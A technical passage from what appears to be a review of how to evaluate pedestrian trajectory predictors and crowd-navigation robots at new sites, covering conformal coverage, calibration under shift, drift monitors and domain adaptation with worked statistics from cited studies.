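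The evaluator first chooses one error to measure, such as the distance between the most probable forecast and the true position after 4.8 seconds. The next step is to collect this error for 999 people in the source setting who were not in the training data, with one forecast per person. The evaluator sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 900th, which might be 1.3 m. This is the 90% radius. For n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the general rule is to take the error at position:

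$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 1000\times 0.9\rceil=900$$

If a new person resembles the 999, their error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 900. This holds as long as the order of the people carries no information, a property called exchangeability. The model doesn't have to be accurate, and the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

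Using several forecasts from one person would break this condition, so Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) calibrated an alarm for unusual pedestrian movement on one randomly chosen point from each trajectory (*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*).

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 999 people the evaluator could have drawn. The true rate varies from set to set, following a Beta(900, 100) distribution with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. With only 99 calibration errors, the standard deviation would be three points. Contreras and colleagues set their alarm to go off wrongly 4% of the time and got 4.4% with their calibration set.

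Now suppose the pilot at the new site has 200 paths, and 150 of them end within 1.3 m of the forecast. Coverage is 75% instead of 90%. If the 200 are independent and the true rate is still 90%, the number inside the radius, X, follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a result this low is:

$$P(X\le150)=\sum_{i=0}^{150}\binom{200}{i}0.9^{\,i}\,0.1^{\,200-i}\approx 9\times10^{-10}$$

That is about one in a billion. If the 200 are worth only 40 independent people, 75% corresponds to 30 out of 40:

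$$P(X\le30)=\sum_{i=0}^{30}\binom{40}{i}0.9^{\,i}\,0.1^{\,40-i}\approx 0.005$$

A one-in-200 chance is still good evidence that the source radius doesn't hold at the new site, but the size of the problem is much less certain. The 95% range for the true coverage is roughly 69% to 81% with 200 independent people and 62% to 88% with 40.

A pilot equivalent to 40 people could easily miss a smaller problem. To keep false alarms below 5%, the evaluator would have to raise an alarm only when 32 or fewer of the 40 were covered. If coverage had fallen to 80%, this test would detect the drop only 56% of the time.

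### What happens to coverage in new places

Safaei's regions are parts of a probability map instead of conformal circles, but the coverage check works the same way. Safaei trained the network on the Stanford Drone Dataset and EgoTraj-Bench, which pairs tracks seen from a moving platform with accurate positions from above, and then tested it on the seven phone clips. The baseline in the table is a constant-velocity model with a bell-shaped spread fitted to the same training data.

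| Time ahead | Network's 90% regions, Stanford | EgoTraj-Bench | New phone clips | Baseline's 90% regions, new phone clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 98% | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| 2.4 s | 96% | 94% | 79% | 80% |
| 4.8 s | 93% | 93% | 76% | 77% |

On the clips, the network and the constant-velocity baseline had almost identical coverage. The baseline doesn't model how people respond to each other, so the low coverage isn't evidence that they respond differently at the new site. Noisy measurements are a likelier cause, since the network's coverage at 4.8 seconds was only 43% for people more than 15 m from the camera. An evaluator should set a source radius for the baseline as well as the network, and compare how far each method's coverage falls.

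Refitting the spread can also correct a misleading comparison between the two methods. The network's advantage over the baseline was largest at 4.8 seconds, but it disappeared when Safaei refitted both methods' spreads on other phone clips. Most of the advantage had come from a spread that was wrong for phone video.

Average coverage can hide a group that the model handles badly. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) points out that regions could reach 90% coverage by covering only the pedestrians who are easy to predict. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives an example from vehicles, using a forecast of constant speed and heading. The 90th-percentile error was nearly the same in Boston (23.9 m) and Singapore (23.7 m), but coverage was only 67% for turning vehicles. In a pilot,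 the evaluator should at least calculate coverage separately for people who turn, stop or meet someone head-on.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports much better figures for pedestrians. It trains on four ETH/UCY scenes and tests on the fifth, and its 90% regions had coverage of 89.5% to 94.5%. But it set the size of those regions using half of the test tracks from the fifth scene. The result shows that a modest local sample can restore the right coverage, but it does not show that a radius set on the training scenes would have given the right coverage at the new one. Restoring coverage may also require larger regions.

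Coverage might not fall even when behaviour has changed. In the corridor where people step left instead of right, the forecast is wrong by 0.8 m, which is inside the 1.3 m radius. The evaluator can detect the change by splitting each error into a part along the direction of travel and a part across it, and keeping the signs. If the sideways errors of people who meet head-on average 0.8 m to the left, the model is predicting that they will step to the wrong side.

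### Confidence that stays high when forecasts fail

Many models output a confidence estimate with their forecasts, which is available before the outcome is known. But the estimate comes from the same training data as the forecasts, so it can be wrong for the same reasons.

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tests DSTIGCN, a graph network that forecasts an ellipse of likely positions, on ETH/UCY. At each of 100 confidence levels, the paper compares the share of true positions inside the ellipse with the expected share, then averages the differences. The average difference was 0.109 when the network was trained and tested on the same scene, and 0.196 when the test scene was left out of the training data. Average displacement error (ADE) rose only from 0.56 to 0.62 m.

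In the ETH scene, training the network on the other scenes even lowered ADE from 1.14 to 0.93 m, because ETH alone has so few tracks. But the calibration error rose from 0.157 to 0.274. A network can therefore have an acceptable ADE at a new site while its uncertainty estimates become much less reliable.

The broadest study of the problem, *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022), tested eleven models that predict from a car's camera whether a pedestrian will cross. The datasets were PIE and two versions of JAAD, one with all visible pedestrians and a smaller one made up mostly of people who cross. Every model did considerably worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than random guesses that matched how often people cross. The models' ranking also changed, with general video networks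 doing as well as models designed for this task.

Gesnouin and colleagues also compared confidence with accuracy. If a model is 90% confident about 100 pedestrians and right about 70 of them, the gap is 0.20. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. When they tried several methods to reduce this error on one video network, low error on familiar data was a poor guide to error under shift. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on validation data, had the lowest error on familiar data, an average of 0.042. Under shift its error doubled to 0.085, while five methods that had looked worse or similar on familiar data had errors between 0.042 and 0.096.

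Gesnouin and colleagues did not test shift cleanly. For each test set, they averaged the predictions of three networks, one trained on each dataset, so one of the three was trained on data from the same dataset as the test set. A robot in a new city would have no such network. Averaging several networks also tends to reduce overconfidence, so 0.085 may understate the problem.

### Accumulating errors over time

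A pilot covers only the days recorded, so the evaluator can keep comparing forecasts with outcomes afterwards and look for a lasting change in the errors. Single large errors are a poor signal because they occur at every site. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors on driving data switch between a low and a high level even in familiar conditions, and adjusted their alarm threshold to the current level.

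Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, went further and monitored the pattern of switching. Their method takes each error together with the one before it, so a sequence that alternates between low and high differs from one with long runs of each. It divides these pairs into blocks of 50 time steps and uses MMD to measure the distance D between each block and pairs from familiar data. It then keeps a running total, W:

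$$W_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\;W_{\text{old}}+D-\zeta)$$

The constant ζ is the typical distance for a familiar block and was set to 0.05 in the experiments. In familiar conditions, W stays near zero. If D is consistently above ζ, W grows until it passes a threshold b and the alarm goes off.

Suppose the alarm threshold b is 0.25, ζ is 0.05, and five blocks have distances D of 0.04, 0.06, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.13. W is then 0, 0.01, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.26, so the alarm goes off at the fifth block, although no single block was extreme. Raising b delays the alarm roughly in proportion, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially. A shift that keeps D below ζ never adds to W, however long it lasts.

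The table gives results for three driving datasets. The last column is the share of familiar cases that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the shifted ones.

| Dataset | AUC, 2025 monitor | AUC, 2026 monitor | False alarms at 95% detection, 2026 monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorways) | 0.88 | 0.93 | 24% |
| nuScenes (mixed city traffic) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 31% |
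| ApolloScape (dense city traffic) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 39% |

Scoring each error on its own, without accumulation, gave an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.74. The 2026 monitor also reduced the delay before an alarm by 15 to 35% at a similar rate of false alarms. In one comparison, the delay was 17.5 time steps, against 26.9 for the 2025 monitor. A delay that short is hard to reconcile with separate blocks of 50 steps, since the alarm can only go off at the end of a block. The paper mentions a sliding window elsewhere, which could explain the shorter delay.

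The shifts in these tests were artificial. Guo and Su moved the observed positions by an average of 0.5 m and at most 1 m, while keeping speeds and accelerations plausible. This raised mean ADE from 1.17 to 2.89 m, so the monitor had to detect errors that had more than doubled. A new venue might raise errors by only 20 or 30%, which would take longer to detect. Pedestrian-heavy streets were also among the hardest scenes in their data, because errors there switched between low and high at 91% of time steps.

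A monitor adapted to pedestrians should take its reference errors from people in the source setting who were not in the training data. Guo and Su estimated theirs from the training data, where a network's errors are usually lower than for new people. Using training errors as the reference could therefore cause false alarms even in the source setting.

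## Testing robots that rely on the predictions

Low forecast error at a new site doesn't guarantee that a robot using the forecasts will be safe there. For example, a forecast could be wrong by 1 m for someone walking away behind the robot without affecting its route, while a 0.3 m error for someone about to cross its path may cause a collision. If the forecasts wrongly place people throughout a clear corridor, the robot may stop unnecessarily. People also react to the robot, which recordings made without robots can't show.

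Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested whether better forecasts made a real robot navigate better. The robot shared a 3.6 m by 4.5 m laboratory space with one or three volunteers. Ten times a second, its planner compared ten short routes with the forecasts and started on the best one, a method called model predictive control. When the volunteers walked normally, Social GAN with 20 forecasts had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.26 m, compared with 0.39 m for constant velocity. But the robot was not significantly faster with Social GAN, nor did it keep significantly further from people.

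With 20 trials per method, the test could have missed a small benefit. The lead in accuracy may also come largely from the scoring, since the paper's graphs show the error of the best of the 20 forecasts. With a single forecast, Social GAN's error was 0.36 m, and it did worse than constant velocity when a volunteer ignored the robot or suddenly turned back.

Later work found similar mismatches between forecast error and navigation. In *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), the forecasting model that gave the best navigation did not consistently have the lowest forecast error. Aslam, Derajic and colleagues used a learned model on a physical robot and reduced forecast errors by up to 76% in sparse crowds (*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, 2025). The navigation results didn't match the forecast scores, because the model's broader predictions made the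 robot more cautious.

### Setting up a closed-loop test

In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on its forecasts, the people around it move, and it forecasts again from the new positions. Simulation allows thousands of such runs without risk to anyone. The evaluator first runs the robot in the crowd it was trained on, then changes one feature of the crowd at a time, such as walking speed, so that any drop in performance can be traced to that change.

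Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that compared the Argoverse and Waymo driving datasets, ran a test of this kind in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*. Their training crowd had 20 simulated people in a 12 m by 12 m area, with random starting points and goals. The people used ORCA to avoid each other but ignored the robot, which had a top speed of 1 m/s. A run ended when the robot reached its goal, collided with someone, or ran out of time after 50 seconds. The researchers also measured intrusions, the share of time the robot spent in places people were about to occupy.

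The robot learned by trial and error, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 for a collision. Its training also limited how far it could enter circles around people's current positions and their next two forecast positions. The circles around the forecast positions grew and shrank with recent forecast errors.

### Adaptive conformal inference

An error radius set once from past errors can be too small in a new crowd. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting it during use. Let α be the miss rate the user wants, such as 10%, and αₜ the miss rate used to choose the radius at step t. After each outcome, the method moves αₜ:

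$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here errₜ is 1 if the person ended up outside the radius and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the error target, which enlarges the next radius, while a hit raises the target slightly, which shrinks the next radius.

Suppose α is 0.10 and γ is 0.05. A miss then lowers the target by 0.045, and a hit raises it by 0.005. This invented run takes its radii from a fixed set of past errors.

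| Step | Error target αₜ | Radius | Actual error | Result | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.3 m | 1.4 m | Miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 1.5 m | 1.7 m | Miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 2.0 m | 1.2 m | Hit | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1.9 m | 0.8 m | Hit | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 1.8 m | 2.1 m | Miss | −0.025 |

No finite radius corresponds to a negative miss rate, so the method makes the radius infinite for the next five forecasts, until hits bring the target back to zero. An infinite radius is harmless in a calculation, but a robot that relies on it can't identify a safe place to move, because the person could be anywhere.

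Gibbs and Candès proved that the miss rate approaches α over time, however the data change. After T forecasts:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With the numbers in the example, the right-hand side is 19/T. If the robot checks four forecasts a second, T is 20 after five seconds, and all 20 forecasts could miss without violating the bound. It takes 1,900 forecasts, or about eight minutes, to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of 10%. A larger step size shortens this time but makes the radius vary more.

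*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The forecasts can still miss often for people who cut in front of the robot. The guarantee also applies to forecasts, not collisions. The robot can't check a forecast for 1.25 seconds ahead until 1.25 seconds have passed, so the radius always reacts late to a sudden change.

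Yao and colleagues used a later version of the method from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also by Gibbs and Candès, which runs several step sizes at once and favours those that have recently worked best. They updated the radius directly, separately for each person and each forecast step. With a step size of 0.1, a miss adds 9 cm to the radius and a hit removes 1 cm. Average coverage was between 90% and 92%, but in the one track they plotted, the first radii were too small. Each person who comes into view starts with new radii, so this problem keeps recurring in a busy place.

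### Changed speeds, changed rules and groups

Yao and colleagues compared their robot with two rule-based methods, a model predictive controller, and two earlier learned systems, SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++. They also trained two reduced versions of their own network, one without the error radii and one with the radii but no limit on entering the circles. The table gives the percentage of 1,250 test runs that ended in success / collision.

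| Robot's method | Training crowd | Some people rushing | Social force crowd | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 15.6 / 21.4 | 12.2 / 19.1 | 12.1 / 6.7 | 2.6 / 97.4 |
| ORCA | 67.8 / 27.5 | 60.3 / 35.0 | 92.6 / 4.9 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| Model predictive control | 73.8 / 25.5 | 49.8 / 49.8 | 89.8 / 10.0 | 69.1 / 29.8 |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1 / 10.9 | 69.7 / 30.3 | 91.3 / 8.7 | 75.7 / 24.3 |
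| CrowdNav++ | 86.1 / 13.8 | 73.2 / 26.7 | 92.5 / 7.5 | 81.8 / 18.1 |
| Reduced, no radii | 92.7 / 7.3 | 74.2 / 25.8 | 95.7 / 4.3 | 71.1 / 28.9 |
| Reduced, radii but no limit | 94.1 / 5.9 | 77.0 / 23.0 | 97.4 / 2.6 | 83.1 / 16.9 |
| Full method, constant velocity | 96.0 / 3.7 | 87.1 / 12.8 | 98.5 / 1.4 | 94.5 / 5.4 |
| Full method, learned forecasts | 96.9 / 2.9 | 87.2 / 12.8 | 99.0 / 1.0 | 94.1 / 5.7 |

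In the training crowd, the full method succeeded in 96.93% of runs, 7.8 percentage points more than SafeCrowdNav (the paper reports the relative improvement, 8.80%). It intruded on people's future positions 2.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for CrowdNav++ and 14.1% for SafeCrowdNav. It was slower, taking 17.5 seconds to reach the goal, while the two earlier systems took 15.0 and 13.1. ORCA had the fewest intrusions, at 1.1%, but collided in more than a quarter of runs, so an evaluator needs to measure both intrusions and collisions.

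In the speed test, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s. The full method's success rate fell by 10 percentage points, about half as much as SafeCrowdNav's. But the full method's collision rate more than quadrupled, to about one run in eight, which would be unacceptable in a railway concourse. Its intrusions rose to 6.8%, still well below the 12.4% for CrowdNav++.

Almost every method did better when the people followed the social force model instead of ORCA. The social force crowd was probably just easier, since ORCA walkers turn more sharply and come closer together in Yao and colleagues' plots. Measuring the transfer gap would require another robot trained in the social force crowd.

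In the group test, people walked in tight clusters. The full method's success rate stayed above 94%, while CrowdNav++ averaged 82%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across copies trained from different random starts. A good result from one copy of such a system is therefore weak evidence of how the next copy will perform.

Comparisons with the reduced versions show that adding the radii as an input raised success in the rushing crowd by 3 points, and limiting entry into the circles raised it by another 10. Replacing the learned forecasts with constant velocity changed success by less than one point in every crowd. For this robot, accounting for forecast errors improved success much more than using a better forecasting model did.

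Yao and colleagues then put the trained system on a small wheeled robot without further training. On an outdoor terrace, the robot slowed for a person crossing its path and passed behind them, and it reached its goal through dense groups. In a separate demonstration, someone who had been circling the robot stopped, and the error region for that person took about three seconds to shrink. These demonstrations show that the system can run on real sensors, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials, collisions or interventions, so the success rate is unknown.

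### People who make way and people who don't

The largest drop in the paper came from changing whether people avoided the robot. Yao and colleagues trained another version of the robot among people who avoided it. This version succeeded in 99% of runs in that crowd but collided in 49.5% of runs when people ignored it. The version trained among people who ignored it did well in both crowds.

Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, found the same problem with Yao and colleagues' method. Success fell from 99.2% to 59.5% when people stopped making way. But they also found that assuming nobody will make way leads to longer routes. In a crowd that did make way, the cautious robot never collided but travelled 16.2 m on average, compared with 10.7 m for the robot trained in that crowd. When a person steps aside, the forecast is wrong, so the adaptive radius grows even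 though the robot has more room.

Their solution estimates from each person's recent motion whether that person is reacting to the robot. The robot starts with the cautious policy and moves towards the cooperative one when the people nearby seem to be making way. In the cooperative crowd, this shortened the path to 11.0 m with 99.3% success. When people ignored the robot, success was 95.5%, slightly below the cautious policy's 97.2%. An evaluator should therefore test the robot in both kinds of crowd and in a mixture, since some people at any real site will be distracted by their phones.

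### Ellipses instead of circles

A circle treats errors in every direction alike, but forecasts of fast walkers often miss mainly along one line. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, published in October, replaced the circles with ellipses. For each person and forecast step, their method collects the past errors e₁ to eₙ as two-dimensional vectors and calculates the ellipse's shape, S, from them. Leaving out a small correction for numerical stability:

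$$M=\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i e_i^{\top}\Big),\qquad S=\frac{M}{\sqrt{\det M}},\qquad \text{score}(e)=\sqrt{e^{\top}S^{-1}e}$$

The identity matrix I makes the region a circle until errors accumulate. Adaptive conformal inference then sets the size of the ellipse from the scores, just as it sets a radius from distances. If errors are typically 0.8 m along one direction and 0.2 m across it, then after many errors, a miss of 0.8 m along that direction and a miss of 0.2 m across it both score 0.4. An ellipse reaching 1.6 m along that direction would reach 0.4 m across it and cover a quarter of the area of a circle of radius 1.6 m.

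Li and colleagues also changed the training by basing the strength of the safety penalty on the worst 5% of recent runs, so that averaging would not hide rare, dangerous encounters. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a version with the new penalty but the old circles. The table gives success / collision percentages, with the circular version's figures calculated from the published differences where necessary.

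| Crowd | Yao and colleagues' method | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crowd | 97.3 / 2.7 | – | 97.8 / 2.2 |
| Crossing flow | 70.6 / 26.8 | 72.3 / 25.5 | 77.7 / 21.4 |
| Merging flow | 77.4 / 19.9 | 80.6 / 15.2 | 84.8 / 13.3 |
| Speed change during the run | 69.8 / 30.1 | 74.5 / 25.1 | 75.4 / 24.3 |

The ellipses account for 5.4 of the 7.0 points of improvement in the crossing flow, but for only 1.0 of 5.7 points when people sped up. The new robot collided less than Yao and colleagues' but intruded on people's space more often in every crowd, for example 6.1% of the time compared with 4.3% in the merging flow.

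The crossing test changed the pedestrians' speed as well as their direction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of direction. Its 11 or 12 crossing pedestrians walked at about 1.8 m/s, compared with around 1 m/s in training. People in the merging flow also walked faster than in training, at 1.15 to 1.55 m/s. Running the same flows at the training speed would show how much of the drop comes from direction.

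Coverage fell well below the 90% target despite the continual updates. In the crossing flow, the circles covered 88% of one-step forecasts at step 10, 52% at step 40 and 91% at step 80, while the ellipses covered 74% at step 40. Each step lasted a quarter of a second, so the low point came ten seconds into the run. Li and colleagues also capped the size of the regions so that the robot could still find a route, but the cap removes the long-run guarantee.

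### When caution stops the robot

Without such a cap, the robot may stop making progress. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on ETH/UCY and used it in simulated crowds that walked towards the robot, across its path or in all directions. One planner they compared treated adaptive conformal regions as areas the robot must not enter, but the regions repeatedly became infinite. With eight people walking towards the robot, this planner seldom collided but never reached the goal in time, and its runs lasted 102 seconds on average.

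CoCoNav instead penalises routes that enter the regions, then checks the planned route against them before moving. If the route fails, the robot looks for a safer manoeuvre, such as slowing or turning, and brakes if it finds none. The robot reached the goal in 90% of runs against the same oncoming crowd, in 39 seconds on average. But each result comes from ten runs, and eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

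Guo and colleagues count a run as a success even if the robot has a collision before reaching its goal. Two planners in one of their comparisons have a success rate of 100% and a collision rate of 20%. Yao and colleagues end a run at the first collision, so the two groups' success rates are not comparable.

### Simulated pedestrians are also models

The main objection to all these tests is that the simulated people may differ from real ones, just as the training data do. Poddar and colleagues cite work by Fraichard and Levesy showing that in common crowd simulators, everyone sees everything and follows the same rules. They also cite Mavrogiannis and colleagues, who found that in a simulated ORCA crowd, an agent that never avoided anyone was safer than the ORCA agents, because the others gave way so readily. A developer who relied on that simulation might conclude that the robot doesn't need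 to avoid people.

Poddar and colleagues' results show that a simulator can reverse the ranking of two prediction methods. In their ORCA simulation, a constant-velocity model predicted pedestrians' motion better than Social GAN, probably because ORCA walkers often move in perfectly straight lines. With real volunteers, Social GAN with 20 forecasts was the more accurate of the two.

Setting up and testing a robot in the same simulator can hide the problem. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set their error radii by simulating how people would react to the robot's planned route. This gave 93% coverage, compared with 85% for radii from crowds without a robot, although the robot reached its goal in 98 or 99 of 100 runs with either method. ORCA controlled the simulated people in both calibration and testing, and Huang and colleagues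 expect real people to be harder to match. Santjoko and colleagues' estimates of who was reacting to the robot were 85% accurate in simulation but 73% accurate on recordings of real people near a moving robot, where guessing would give 50%. The scoring differed slightly, but some loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

None of these simulations reproduced a particular country or venue. To bring them closer to the site, an evaluator can fit the simulated walkers' speeds, spacing and passing side to the pilot recording, then use a two-sample test to look for remaining differences. The evaluator can also replay the recorded tracks around a simulated robot. The motion is real, but the people can't react to the robot, so a replay only tests it among people who ignore it. If a robot does well in a fitted simulation, in a replay and with more than one set of walking rules, the result is less likely to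 depend on the quirks of one simulator.

Real-world trials include things the simulations leave out, such as missed detections, delayed commands and people who are curious about the robot. But they are usually too small to show that collisions are rare. Santjoko and colleagues' adaptive robot completed all 30 of its trials on real hardware, compared with 23 for the robot trained to expect cooperation. The pedestrians in those trials were virtual, and the researchers told the robot which ones would react. With real people, 30 trials without a collision would only rule out a collision rate above about 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 such trials.

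A supervised trial can provide information sooner if the evaluator also counts near misses, unnecessary stops and supervisor interventions. The evaluator should also ask the people who shared the space with the robot about their experience. Poddar and colleagues' volunteers said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable when it used Social GAN, although this difference had not shown up in its travel time or its distance from them.

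## Adapting a model or training it to transfer

If a pilot recording shows that a model's errors are too large at a new site, the developer can try to fix the model. Domain adaptation adjusts a model using some data from the target setting, while domain generalisation trains it to transfer without any. The options depend on whether the developer has complete paths from the new site, only the observed part of each path, or no data because the site hasn't opened yet.

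### Matching features with unlabelled tracks

An unlabelled track contains the positions a model receives but not the path it should forecast. Xu and colleagues, who ran the 20-pair test on ETH/UCY, built a graph network called the Transferable GNN that learns from such tracks. Its training repeats four steps:

1. Encode everyone in a source scene and everyone in a target scene with the same network. Each person's track becomes a list of 512 numbers, called features.
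2. Average the lists within each scene, giving more weight to the people the network treats as most representative. This gives one list for the source, c_S, and one for the target, c_T.
3. Forecast the paths in the source scene and measure the error. The target's future paths play no part.
4. Adjust the network to reduce both the forecast error and the distance between the two averages:

$$L=L_{\text{forecast}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert c_S-c_T\rVert^2$$

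D is a fixed scaling constant, and λ sets how much the distance matters. Suppose a change to the network would raise the forecast loss by 0.1 and reduce the scaled distance by 0.3. Training would favour that change if λ were 1 but not if it were 0.1.

With λ at 1, the network's best-of-20 average displacement error (ADE) over the 20 pairs was 0.96 m, compared with 1.22 m for the best existing networks. It had the lowest error in every pair. But the result depends heavily on λ. With λ at 0.01 the ADE was 1.19 m, and at 10 it was 1.31 m, worse than the best networks without alignment. Xu and colleagues compared these weights by their errors on the same 20 pairs. A developer without future paths from the new site can't do that, and could easily choose a weight that makes the model worse.

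The improvement also looks smaller when compared with the constant-velocity baseline. Zhao and colleagues published the baseline's error for each scene, and the Transferable GNN has a lower error in only six of the 20 pairs, even though it makes 20 forecasts and the baseline makes one.

### How alignment can erase a real difference

Aligning features makes sense when the difference between two sites is irrelevant to the forecast, such as the direction of the camera's axes. If people behave differently at the two sites, alignment can remove information that the model needs.

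Suppose a single feature records whether a person is about to turn towards a café, with 1 for turning and 0 for going straight on. In the source setting 20% of people turn, and in the target setting 60% do. The averages are 0.2 and 0.6, so the alignment penalty pushes the network to give the same share of people a 1 at both sites. Call that share p. The network must then be wrong about at least |p − 0.2| of the people in the source setting and |p − 0.6| of those in the target setting:

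$$|p-0.2|+|p-0.6|\ge 0.4$$

The forecast loss uses only source paths, so training keeps p near 0.2 and nearly all of the error falls on the target. About 40% of people in the target would get the wrong forecast, although the unaligned feature gave the correct forecast for everyone. In practice, the effect would be weaker because the penalty is only one part of the loss and the network has many features.

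Alignment also can't correct a change in how people respond to the same situation. In the corridor where people step left instead of right, the features at the two sites already match, so aligning them still leaves the network forecasting a step to the right.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid one form of this problem in *Trajectory Prediction Method for person under WSN*. Before aligning the speeds it predicts at the two sites, their network multiplies the target's speeds by the ratio between the sites' observed speeds, so a difference in average walking speed adds little to the penalty. For other features, they replace the fixed distance with a second network, which is trained to distinguish source features from target features while the encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. This adversarial training can find differences that a comparison of averages would miss,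 but it can also erase more differences.

Jiang and colleagues report that their model reduced ADE by 17.6% and final displacement error (FDE) by 19.1% on ETH/UCY compared with existing methods. If the comparison were with the Transferable GNN's ADE of 0.96 m, their model's ADE would be about 0.79 m, still well above the 0.52 m that Zhao and colleagues measured for constant velocity.

Self-training is another way to use unlabelled tracks. The model forecasts the missing paths, and the developer retrains it on those forecasts, or only the most confident ones, as if they were true. Jiang and colleagues list one such method, by Poibrenski and colleagues, among earlier work on adaptation. Self-training can help if the model's forecasts are mostly right and it needs more examples of, say, slower walkers. But in the corridor, the model would label every encounter with a step to the right, train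 on those labels and become more confident in its mistake.

Developers seldom need either method for pedestrians, because a continuous recording soon captures the rest of most paths. The exception is a site where tracks are short, such as a doorway that people cross in three seconds or a crowd in which the tracker repeatedly loses track of individuals.

### Adding corrections to constant velocity

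When there is no data from the new site, the developer can build in something that holds almost everywhere. Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, a different group from the one that calibrated error radii for robots, used the constant-velocity baseline as a motion prior. The network doesn't forecast the whole path. It forecasts a correction, Δ, to the baseline's path:

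$$\hat{y}_t=p_0+t\,(p_0-p_{-1})+\Delta_t$$

If a network trained on slow walkers receives a fast one, the first part of the forecast already has the person moving fast, so the network only has to predict how the person will depart from that part.

They also changed the training to reduce the influence of layout. Their method, Train-on-Best-Motion, draws five straight paths at different angles to the person's heading and trains the network to correct whichever is closest to the path the person actually took. If a curved pavement makes everyone bear left, one of the angled paths accounts for most of the turn, so less of it is left for the network to learn.

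Huang and colleagues tested these changes on the same 20 pairs, without any target data. The table gives best-of-20 averages for Social-STGCNN. The last row is from Zhao and colleagues.

| Method | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one real scene | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| With rotated, mirrored and reversed paths added | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Trained only on artificial straight paths | 0.47 | 0.87 |
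| With motion prior | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| With motion prior and Train-on-Best-Motion | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| With motion prior and added paths | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Constant velocity, 20 varied forecasts | 0.47 | 1.02 |

In the transfer from ETH to Hotel, the motion prior reduced ADE from 1.06 to 0.65 m, and the prior and added paths together reduced it to 0.28 m. But in the transfer from Zara 1 to ETH, the prior raised ADE from 0.66 to 0.78 m.

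A network trained only on straight lines at constant speeds, with no real pedestrians, did about as well as the network with the prior, and its ADE matched that of varied constant velocity. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the network behave like the baseline. The best combination beat varied constant velocity by 7 cm in ADE, but the two results come from different papers. This combination also can't learn which side people pass on, because of the mirrored paths.

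The network can even make a correct prior worse. Huang and colleagues tested it on artificial people walking in straight lines at 2 m/s, for whom constant velocity has no error. With the added paths but no prior, the network's ADE was 2.76 m. Adding the prior reduced it to 0.58 m, all of which came from the network's corrections.

These results also cast doubt on how much alignment contributed to the Transferable GNN. When Huang and colleagues ran two ordinary networks with no prior and no target data, the ADEs were 0.89 and 0.71 m, both lower than the Transferable GNN's 0.96 m. Xu and colleagues had reported 1.22 m for the same two designs, but Huang and colleagues had changed Social-STGCNN's decoder and tuned the settings of both networks. Careful training may therefore have mattered more than alignment.

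### Training on several places

Training on several settings may teach a network which patterns hold in all of them. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Aligned Network for Generalized Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, trained a network on two datasets at once and aligned the datasets' features, so it needed no data from the target. The network processes each track one step at a time, together with the neighbours' positions, and training penalises the distance between the two datasets' features at every observed step. The Transferable GNN instead aligns one summary of the whole observed track.

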